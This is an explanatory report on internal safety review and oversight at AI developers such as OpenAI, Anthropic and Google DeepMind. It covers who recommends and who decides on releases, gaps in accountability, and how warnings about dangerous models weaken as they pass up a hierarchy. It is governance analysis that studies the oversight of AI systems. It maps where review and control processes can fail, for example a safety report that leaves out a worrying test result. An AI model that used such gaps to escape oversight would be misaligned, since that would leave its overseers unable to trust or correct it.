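# Internal safety review and oversight roles at AI developers, and how well they work

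## What are internal safety review roles, and what would it mean for them to work?

In an internal safety review, an AI developer checks its own models before training them further, using them in-house or releasing them to the public. At large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who do this work form a review layer below the chief executive and above, or beside, the research and product teams. Some run safety teams, others sit on advisory groups or committees, and a few are responsible for making sure the company follows its own rules.

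Many of those rules appear in a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities (such as useful help with a biological weapon) to the safeguards the developer must then have. Twelve developers published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They read only documents, so the scores measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what the companies do.

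### One release, step by step

The AI-testing organisation METR wrote a template for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which describes a release in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. METR says it is not claiming that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the order of events is useful.

While training a model, a team runs quick, partly automatic tests at each doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to more staff. Before release, evaluators run a fuller set of tests and compare the results with risk tiers that the company set in advance. In the August 2025 version of the tiers, a model reaches one tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges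 that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would then need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model, and would have to check who its customers were before giving them the advanced hacking capabilities.

Next, a reviewer assesses the evidence, which takes more judgement than comparing a score with a threshold. If the model solves 44% of the challenges, six points below the threshold, the reviewer has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability, whether the challenges resemble real attacks, and whether six points is a comfortable margin given how fast users find better ways to prompt a model. The reviewer writes up their conclusions, often with a recommendation. An executive then decides whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. A board committee oversees the process, mostly by reading reports and questioning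 the executive.

### Why developers have reviewers, and why people distrust them

The executive in this story has a company to run and probably can't tell a good biosecurity test from a bad one. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, wrote that one reason risks go unmanaged is that the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time. Reviewers are supposed to supply all three.

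These roles are also supposed to correct for bias. The people who build a model often run the tests on it during training, and Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that their wish to ship quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. Safety frameworks can make this worse. If inadequate safeguards mean a pause, and a pause is extremely costly, everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate, and people may follow the letter of the policy while ignoring its purpose. Most directors work part-time and depend for their information on executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

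The same facts also give reasons for distrust. A reviewer who stands between the builders and the executive can soften bad news or hold it back instead of passing it on, and may not have heard it in the first place. Schuett, drawing on research into financial firms, noted that people who monitor risk may not realise they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them, and that those who work close to profit-seekers can come to share their appetite for risk. He also reported an old complaint about layered control, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". An executive can also answer critics by pointing to a completed review, whatever the review contained.

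Both arguments are about how review works, and both could be true of the same company. Reviewers might catch honest mistakes in routine releases and still serve as cover for the few releases where a lot of money is at stake.

### Four kinds of role

A reviewer may have a decision right, which is the formal power to approve or stop something, or may only be able to make recommendations. This difference matters more than the reviewer's job title, which is a poor guide to what they can do.

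A *safety lead* runs a team that studies dangers, builds safeguards or designs tests. The lead chooses what the team works on and can usually take a concern to senior executives, but someone else decides whether to release. In an *advisory group*, people from several parts of the company read the evidence and make a recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a group but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, and noted that the company's leaders could decide without the group.

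A *committee with a veto* must approve a release before it can go ahead. The strength of the veto depends on who can overrule the committee, replace its members or rewrite the policy that grants the veto. A *compliance officer* has the narrower job of checking whether the company followed its own framework and the law, and often also receives reports of breaches. An honest officer may find a dangerous model compliant if the framework is lax, or find a breach involving a harmless one.

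One person can hold two of these roles at once. In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues read, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included both overseeing how the company carried out the policy and approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models.

Published frameworks can leave it unclear who holds which power. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve developers at least half marks for their protocols on whether to go ahead with a model, and six of them scored 75%, partly for setting out who decides. Yet they also criticized phrases such as "may consider" around actions as serious as pausing development, and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The most likely explanation is that the documents name the person who normally approves a model but are vaguer about who can block it.

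### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies use the three lines model to sort such roles. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published the current version in 2020.

People in the first line provide the product and manage its risks. At an AI developer, on Schuett's mapping, these are the research leads and product managers, up to the executives in charge of research and products. People in the second line give them expert help, but also monitor and challenge them. They are usually risk managers, along with lawyers who only advise. The third line is internal audit, which here means a specific department, not just any audit done in-house. Its staff work independently of management and answer to the board, which hires and fires their head. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and a chief auditor tells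 it how far to trust that estimate. The board has no number, although the IIA concedes that logically it is a line too.

The lines describe duties and don't have to match boxes on an organisation chart. The IIA allows one team, or even one person, to have duties in both the first and the second. Schuett offered a rule for legal and compliance teams that helps with the harder cases: they belong to the first line if they are actually responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if they have no decision power and merely support those who do. Extended to the four kinds of role, the rule gives roughly this:

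| Role | Power over a release | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | Recommends | First when the team builds safeguards; second when it tests and challenges the work of others |
| Advisory group | Recommends | Second |
| Committee with a veto | Approves or stops | Second for its checking; also first when it approves releases and so shares responsibility for the risk |
| Compliance officer | Reports breaches, sometimes approves | Second; also first if the officer takes the decision |

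The entries are debatable. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer belonged to the first line or the second. Schuett thought companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because people in those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

None of the four roles belongs to the third line. The IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even when their holders report directly to the board, so a review layer made up of these roles is part of the management whose decisions it reviews. Internal audit, the third line, is meant to provide the missing independence, but seven of the twelve developers scored zero for it in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and the highest scorer, Microsoft, got 50%. Some of the seven may well have audit departments that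 their frameworks don't mention. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have one, though these departments usually gave little attention to the wider social risks of AI.

A company can assign every role to its proper line and still release something dangerous. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% of respondents who had heard of the model worked at organisations that followed it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. He did find some evidence for internal audit on its own, including a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinationals in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though perceived risk is a weak measure of actual risk.

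### What accountability means

A company can also do plenty of checking without anybody having to answer for the result. The distinction between checking and accountability usually comes from public administration, where Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

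Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires both a duty to explain and the power to impose consequences. Bovens thought it does, because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever uses them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He counted fines, forced resignations, ruinous publicity, and vetoes by the forum as sanctions, and he didn't require the forum to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually can't punish an agency but can expose it, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

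In the schematic release, the organisation chart does not show who is accountable to whom. If the executive can ignore an advisory group that asks why a model was released against its advice, the executive is not accountable to that group. If the executive also sets the reviewers' pay and can dismiss them, the reviewers are accountable to the person they review. But an advisory group with no formal power can still matter, as an ombudsman can, if it reports to a board that is prepared to act.

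Publishing a safety report does not amount to accountability on this definition, because readers generally have no right to question the company. Consultation doesn't either, because Bovens treats accountability as answering for conduct after the fact and separates it from advice given before a decision. The veto is harder to classify, since a committee uses it before the release. The sensible reading is that the committee holds the builders to account for work already done (the tests they ran, the safeguards they built), while the executive still has to answer to somebody for the release.

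Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and a private company owes the public fewer explanations than a ministry does, so it is always worth asking who an AI developer's forum is. More accountability is not automatically better. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) proposed a tool for assessing accountability arrangements in response to other scholars' claims of both "deficits" and "overloads" of accountability.

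### Four tests

Whether a review layer works comes down to what happens when a model is in fact dangerous:

1. The reviewers learn of the danger.
2. They say so to someone with the power to act.
3. The decision changes as a result.
4. They leave a record that others can check.

In the case of the model that solved 44% of the hacking challenges, the reviewer suspects that the testers did not try hard enough and asks for a second round. The model then solves 53%, which puts it in the tier, and the reviewer recommends a delay until the company can check its customers' identities. The executive releases the model on schedule anyway, reasoning that a competitor already sells something similar. The published safety report gives the 44% and leaves out the second round. The reviewer learned of the danger and spoke up, but the decision stayed the same and nobody outside the company could find out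 that the reviewer had objected. If the executive had agreed to the delay but the report had still omitted the second round, the layer would have passed every test except the one on records, and an outsider could not have told this company from one that never had a problem.

The executive may have been right to leave the decision unchanged, because the competitor's model may have made the delay pointless. Anyone judging that needs to know the reasons as well as the outcome, which is one argument for keeping the objection and the reply on file.

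Influence on the decision is the hardest of the four to observe because it depends on what the company would have done without the review. Bovens points out that accountability also works through prevention and anticipation. A team that expects hard questions may fix its model before the reviewer sees it, leaving the reviewer nothing to object to. A committee that has never used its veto may deter teams from submitting bad models, or it may be so weak that it approves everything. Counting vetoes can't distinguish these cases, but a record of earlier drafts, failed tests and added safeguards might.

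Such a file has to exist before anyone needs it. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, makes this point about serious incidents. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as presented by the Future of Life Institute, warns that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident. The same can happen to a reviewer's objection made in a meeting or a chat message. A director, an outside assessor or a regulator could check the record without it being made public, provided that they can see the test results and the disagreement as well as the company's conclusion.

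## Who recommends and who decides at the main AI developers?

At OpenAI, a group of employees makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and one designated officer decided together. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to internal councils, and Microsoft's left it to senior executives. Meta and xAI have published much less. This information comes from company policies, which describe how decisions are meant to be made.

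### OpenAI, from test result to release

OpenAI adopted its first safety framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model creates a new kind of danger, it reaches the Critical threshold, which requires safeguards even during development. Both thresholds concern dangers on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

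A decision to release a model goes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. OpenAI has set scores in advance that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can take into account how good the tests were as well as the scores, and it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability.
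3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that would remain.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and recommends stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision.
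6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports from the leadership. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The options in step 4 do not include "do not release this model". A SAG that finds the safeguards inadequate is supposed to say what would make the release acceptable, and OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. For most releases this is sensible, since a reviewer who only says no isn't much help to the people who have to fix the problem. But a reviewer who thinks no existing safeguard is good enough would have to request one that doesn't exist yet.

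The SAG does have the final say on a few things. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and so determine what OpenAI tests for. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that only its staff use if they are a substantial advance, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. The power to decide what is covered could matter quite a lot, because whether an advance is "substantial" is a judgement call and a model that falls outside the framework skips the whole process.

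OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise on releases. The leadership can reject its recommendation or decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". A company might want this rule because a committee could otherwise block a decision by never finishing its review. But the rule applies to any decision, including one to release a model before the SAG has finished. OpenAI has a separate fast track for emergencies, in which it can ask the SAG to process a report urgently and the chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with the leadership.

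### Who sits on the SAG and the SSC

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the role is expected to rotate. In its summary of the 2025 revision, OpenAI described the members as safety leaders from across the company. The framework doesn't name them or give their number.

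The chief executive or a delegate picks the SAG's members, decides each year whether to keep them, and can reject their advice. In Bovens's terms, the SAG is accountable to the leadership, not the other way round.

The SSC is the only body in the process that sits outside management. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, at first to make recommendations on safety and security. That September, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent board oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. It also said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee's job as overseeing major model releases.

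OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the committee "visibility" into the process and lets it demand information, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI's documents don't make clear whether the committee can delay a release alone or must first persuade the rest of the board. The committee would be stronger if it could act alone, though the difference might be small in a real dispute, because directors who aren't on the committee would probably rely on those who are.

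### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The basic division of labour has lasted since the first version. According to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the December 2023 document created the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk. The 2025 revision dropped the two lowest risk levels, "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in running the process. It also introduced the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. These reports are probably the most useful change for the SAG, because they set out what staff must submit to it.

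The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework says that "we" must meet these conditions, so it is unclear whether the SAG has to confirm that they are met or the leadership can do so alone. The SAG must consider competitors' models when it judges safeguards, which suggests that it would at least have a say.

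In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so the six steps still apply. It also adds three things.

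When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it writes a justification that records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate".

OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is legally responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the EU, and its board, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention, oversees the risks there.

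The third addition is a process for changing the new framework. The SAG, the heads of several departments and the executive leadership can all propose updates, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. The company presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval, and publishes the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For changes to the Preparedness Framework itself, the SAG recommends and the leadership decides, as with a release. A chief executive who dislikes a rule can therefore overrule the SAG on a particular model or change the rule, unless the board intervenes.

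OpenAI's list of people who may propose updates includes a Head of Preparedness. Less than three months after OpenAI published the list, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's framework after Astra

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 framework as the one that applied. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't say who specifies them or who decides that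 they are good enough for development to resume.

OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it needed an approach that went beyond the current version of the framework. The same post describes how staff well below the SAG can stop work. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This stopping rule is more concrete than anything in the release process. It sets out who acts and how fast, and the people on call don't have to prove that anything is wrong before they stop the work.

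On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November it had begun to require a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out these stages and adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

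The blog post's "may" is weaker than the wording of the 2025 framework, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the evidence on every covered deployment. The post might just be loosely worded, or OpenAI might now have so many reviews that it sends only some of them to the SAG. Sending only some would be reasonable as long as somebody had written down which ones the SAG should get.

### Anthropic

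Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has logged revisions on the same page since (Anthropic, 2023). By July 2026 it had published eight versions, and version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, was in force.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of making its Responsible Scaling Policy work. Under version 2.2 of the policy (May 2025), staff wrote a report on what a model could do and, if it needed stronger safeguards, another on whether those safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the RSO then made the final decision together. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision, the underlying report, and the feedback on it from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the LTBT.

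Anthropic's reviewer, the RSO, shared the decision, whereas OpenAI's SAG only gives advice. Unlike at OpenAI, internal criticism also reached the directors automatically, before the release. But the RSO is one person, who under this arrangement shared responsibility for the release as well as for checking it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. A co-founder can probably say no to a chief executive more easily than most employees can, but he also has a good deal to gain if the company does well.

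Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic doesn't mention the RSO or the chief executive in its public summaries of the 2026 versions, so it is unclear from them whether the two still decide together. It also doesn't name the current RSO in the log.

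With the move to Risk Reports, reviewers can look at all the models at once and pick up risks that add up across several of them, which a review of one model at a time would miss. But a new model may come out between two reports, so the rules for updating them early matter a lot. Version 3.3 of the policy refined those rules. Version 3.1 had made it explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. That lets the decision-makers pause, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can't persuade them to.

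The LTBT is a group of trustees outside Anthropic's management, and its main power is to elect some of the company's directors. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave it a more direct role in safety review. The trustees can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of external reviewers and brief them regularly.

The trustees' power to approve reviewers is a real decision right. It is useful because a company that picks its own examiner can pick a lenient one. However, Anthropic did not announce any matching power over models. If a review found problems and the executives went ahead anyway, the trustees would have to rely on the directors or on their own power to change the directors, which is slow compared with a release schedule. That power may still influence executives beforehand, because they know the trustees elect part of the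 board.

Anthropic's log also has an example of why it matters who can change the rules. In October 2024 the company reported several cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The reasoning is plausible, and few companies volunteer this kind of information, but Anthropic was able to loosen a deadline that it had itself missed.

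Changes to thresholds have the same effect and are harder for outsiders to judge. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders whom Anthropic's security had to be able to stop, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reviewer who applies the rules faithfully can reach a different answer about the same model after such an edit.

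### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave its committees more formal power than OpenAI gives the SAG. When a model reached a set warning level, a corporate governance body had to approve the plan for dealing with the risk. If the model reached one of the framework's critical levels, general release had to wait until such a body found the safety case adequate, so on paper the body could veto the release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

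Who holds the veto is less clear. The framework gave three examples of suitable bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It didn't specify which council handles which kind of case, who sits on them or who can overrule them. In 2025, however, Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. So at least some of the people who hold the veto are senior executives.

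Microsoft's document, also from February 2025, is called the Frontier Governance Framework too. Staff send their assessment of a model and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. The framework doesn't name them, but it places the process under internal audit and the board, which is consistent with Stelling and colleagues giving Microsoft the highest mark for internal audit.

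Meta and xAI have published little about who makes these decisions. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, "leadership" reviews the assessment of remaining risk and then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. Meta didn't say who this leadership was or describe a standing committee with defined powers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI provided for individual "risk owners", each responsible for an area of risk, but said very little about who has the final say over a release. Both companies may well have more elaborate unpublished procedures, but outsiders can't hold them to those.

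All four documents date from 2025, and developers revise such policies often. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between February and May 2026. The table gives the powers as each company described them and adds the year where the description may be out of date.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | What they review | Recommendation or decision right | Who can overrule them | What is published |
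|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | Internal safety leaders, unnamed | OpenAI's leadership, for one year | Capabilities, safeguards, threat models | Recommends on releases; decides whether unclear cases are covered | The chief executive or a delegate; the board | Test results and the company's reasons for release, sometimes redacted |
| OpenAI: SSC | Directors; Zico Kolter named as chair in 2024 | Not stated in the frameworks | Release decisions; material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Can demand reports; the board can reverse decisions | Not stated | Its role, in outline |
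| Anthropic: RSO (2025) | One officer; Jared Kaplan from October 2024 | Not stated | Capability and safeguard reports; compliance with the RSP | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Not stated | The RSP and a log of changes |
| Anthropic: LTBT (2026) | Trustees outside management | The existing trustees | Risk Reports, through briefings and external reviews | Can request an external review; approves the reviewers; no announced veto on releases | Not stated | Its new powers, in summary |
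| Google DeepMind: councils (2025) | Some leaders named | Not stated | Response plans and safety cases | Approve or withhold approval | Not stated | The framework |
| Microsoft: executive officers (2025) | Unnamed executives or delegates | Not stated | Assessments and a recommendation to release | Decide | Subject to board oversight | The framework |
| Meta: leadership (2025) | Unnamed | Not stated | Remaining risk after safeguards | Decides | Not stated | The framework |
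| xAI: risk owners (2025) | Unnamed individuals | Not stated | One area of risk each | Unclear | Not stated | The framework |

### What the documents leave undefined

If OpenAI's chief executive released a model whose safeguards the SAG had found inadequate, the company would have a record of the SAG's view, because its 2025 framework commits it to documenting the reports the SAG receives and the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. OpenAI would publish its reasons for the release.

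But OpenAI doesn't require the chief executive to answer the SAG's objections in writing, or require anyone to tell the SSC that the two disagreed. The SSC can ask for any report it needs, but it may not know there is a disagreement to ask about. The written justification in the newer framework has to explain why the risk is acceptable, but it could do so without mentioning that the SAG disagreed. OpenAI may already brief the committee on every such disagreement, in which case it could easily commit to doing so.

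The framework also doesn't specify whether the SSC sees a decision before or after the release, which matters a great deal for a model that can't easily be withdrawn. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required the company to share the decision and the feedback with the board and the LTBT before going ahead.

It is unclear which board makes the final decision at OpenAI. The 2025 framework refers to the board of OpenAI, while the 2026 framework places the SSC under the board of the OpenAI Foundation and gives oversight in the EU to the directors of the Irish company. OpenAI doesn't say whether those directors could block a release in Europe that the Foundation's board had accepted.

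The frameworks also cover different harms. The newer one applies to harms as small as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The SAG's listed duties are all tied to the Preparedness Framework, so it isn't clear who has to review a model that is dangerous only because it is manipulative.

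OpenAI says even less about disagreement inside the SAG. The chair can settle any question, and no stated rule requires a minority view to be recorded or passed to the chief executive. The framework also has no rule against members judging safeguards that their own teams built, which could easily happen in a group of internal safety leaders. OpenAI does not say whether the leadership can remove a member before the year is up, or must give a reason for not reappointing one.

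Anthropic doesn't specify in its summary how often "regular" briefings take place, so they could be monthly or yearly. It also doesn't say what happens if the LTBT asks for an external review that the company thinks is unnecessary, or whether the company must do anything in response to a critical review.

OpenAI's process is now least strict at the start. Determinations "may" go to the SAG but don't have to, so someone must choose which ones do. OpenAI has not said who chooses or whether they record the choice. If a determination never reaches the SAG, the chief executive has no recommendation to overrule and the board has nothing on file to review.

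## What happens to a warning as it passes up through a layer of reviewers?

A warning that a model may be dangerous usually passes through several people before it reaches the chief executive. At OpenAI, testers run the evaluations, staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses the report to write a recommendation for the chief executive or a delegate. The warning can be weakened at each handover. People have to summarise, and may leave out something that turns out to matter. They may also want the company to make a particular decision, and choose their words to bring it about.

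These causes need different remedies. A better reporting template might help an honest reviewer who writes bad summaries, but it won't do much about one who writes to create a particular impression.

### How doubt disappears from a report

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described a problem with summaries that they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can't check the reasoning and mostly has to decide how far to trust that person.

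The model that solved 44% of the hacking challenges fell below the 50% threshold. Suppose the tester also noted that the software crashed during a dozen of the challenges, and that another week of work might raise the score by ten points. The report gives the 44% and mentions that further testing could improve the estimate. The reviewers' recommendation describes the model as below the threshold, and the executive concludes that hacking isn't a problem with this model. Each version is a fair summary of the one before. The threshold makes things worse because it leads people to replace an uncertain number with a yes or a no.

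Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty on purpose. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some think explicit figures would convey more precision than the evidence warrants. Some weather forecasters still dislike giving the probability of rain. But a decision-maker who isn't told how strong the evidence is has to guess, and may guess wrong.

### Williamson's model of control loss

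The economist Oliver Williamson worked out what happens when such losses pile up. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If this fraction is α between each pair of neighbouring levels, and the organisation has n levels, the share that survives from top to bottom is

A = α^(n − 1)

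and the control loss is 1 − A. Williamson used the term for data going up as well as for instructions going down, so the formula also applies to a warning.

A warning that passes through four levels is handed over three times, and the losses compound. If each handover preserves 90% of what matters, 73% remains after all three. At 80%, only 51% remains. OpenAI's route from tester to chief executive has about three handovers. A fourth, to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), would lower those figures to 66% and 41%. To keep 90% of a warning through three handovers, each would have to preserve about 96.5%.

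The multiplication assumes that no one later restores what one person loses. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends this assumption with a two-step example. If 90% of an instruction reaches the first manager intact, and that manager passes on 95% of it correctly, 85.5% reaches the worker. It would be odd to expect the manager to restore the missing 10%, because the manager never received it.

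Williamson took the mechanism from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories, arguments and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last one drew a recognisable cat. In the spoken chains, names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions turned into their opposites. Participants often felt they had passed on everything important.

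Written reports should preserve a warning much better than memory does, and nobody has measured α at an AI developer, so the 90% is only an illustration. Bartlett's remark about satisfied participants is still worrying, because a reviewer who has dropped the most important part of a warning probably doesn't know it, and so can't tell the executive that something is missing.

Under the formula, having as few levels as possible seems best, but each manager then has to listen to more people. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give the example of a company with a hundred workers, which needs three levels if each manager can handle ten subordinates and four if each can handle only five. If managers with ten subordinates pass on 85% of what they hear and managers with five pass on 90%, about 72% of the information reaches the top of the three-level company and 73% reaches the top of the four-level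 one. Similarly, an executive who abolished the reviewers and read every test report alone might absorb less than one who kept them.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that losses need not accumulate, because effective monitoring could keep errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn disagree, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. Their objection holds for a reviewer who sees only the summary, but one who reads the original test logs can restore what the summary left out. OpenAI's SAG can do something similar when it asks for a "deep dive". In Williamson's terms, a reviewer with access to the logs removes the earlier handovers from the chain.

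In 1978, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that the number of levels doesn't limit the size of a firm if workers can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think their argument depends on far-fetched assumptions and cite a mathematical refutation. Whoever is right, a company could, with little effort, pick a few safety reports at random and compare them with the logs.

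The two authors extended the model by letting the quality of communication change over time, and reached a gloomier conclusion than the original. Their computer simulation led them to conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A simulation is limited support for such a broad claim, but the mechanism is plausible, because a superior who has lost touch lacks the information needed to diagnose the problem. An executive who gets only reassuring reports can't tell from them whether the models are safe or the reporting has broken down.

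Some kinds of information also pass between levels with less loss than others. William Ouchi analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways managers control staff: watching how they work (behaviour control) and measuring what they produce (output control). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions.

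Ouchi studied how managers control people, so his results apply to warnings only by analogy. In that analogy, a test score is an output and the testers' effort is behaviour. If the analogy holds, we would expect the 44% to reach the executive intact, but the tester's doubts about how the team got it to be weakened or lost.

### When the messenger wants a particular decision

So far we have assumed that everyone is trying to inform their boss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of a sender with other motives. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the recipient can't verify it.

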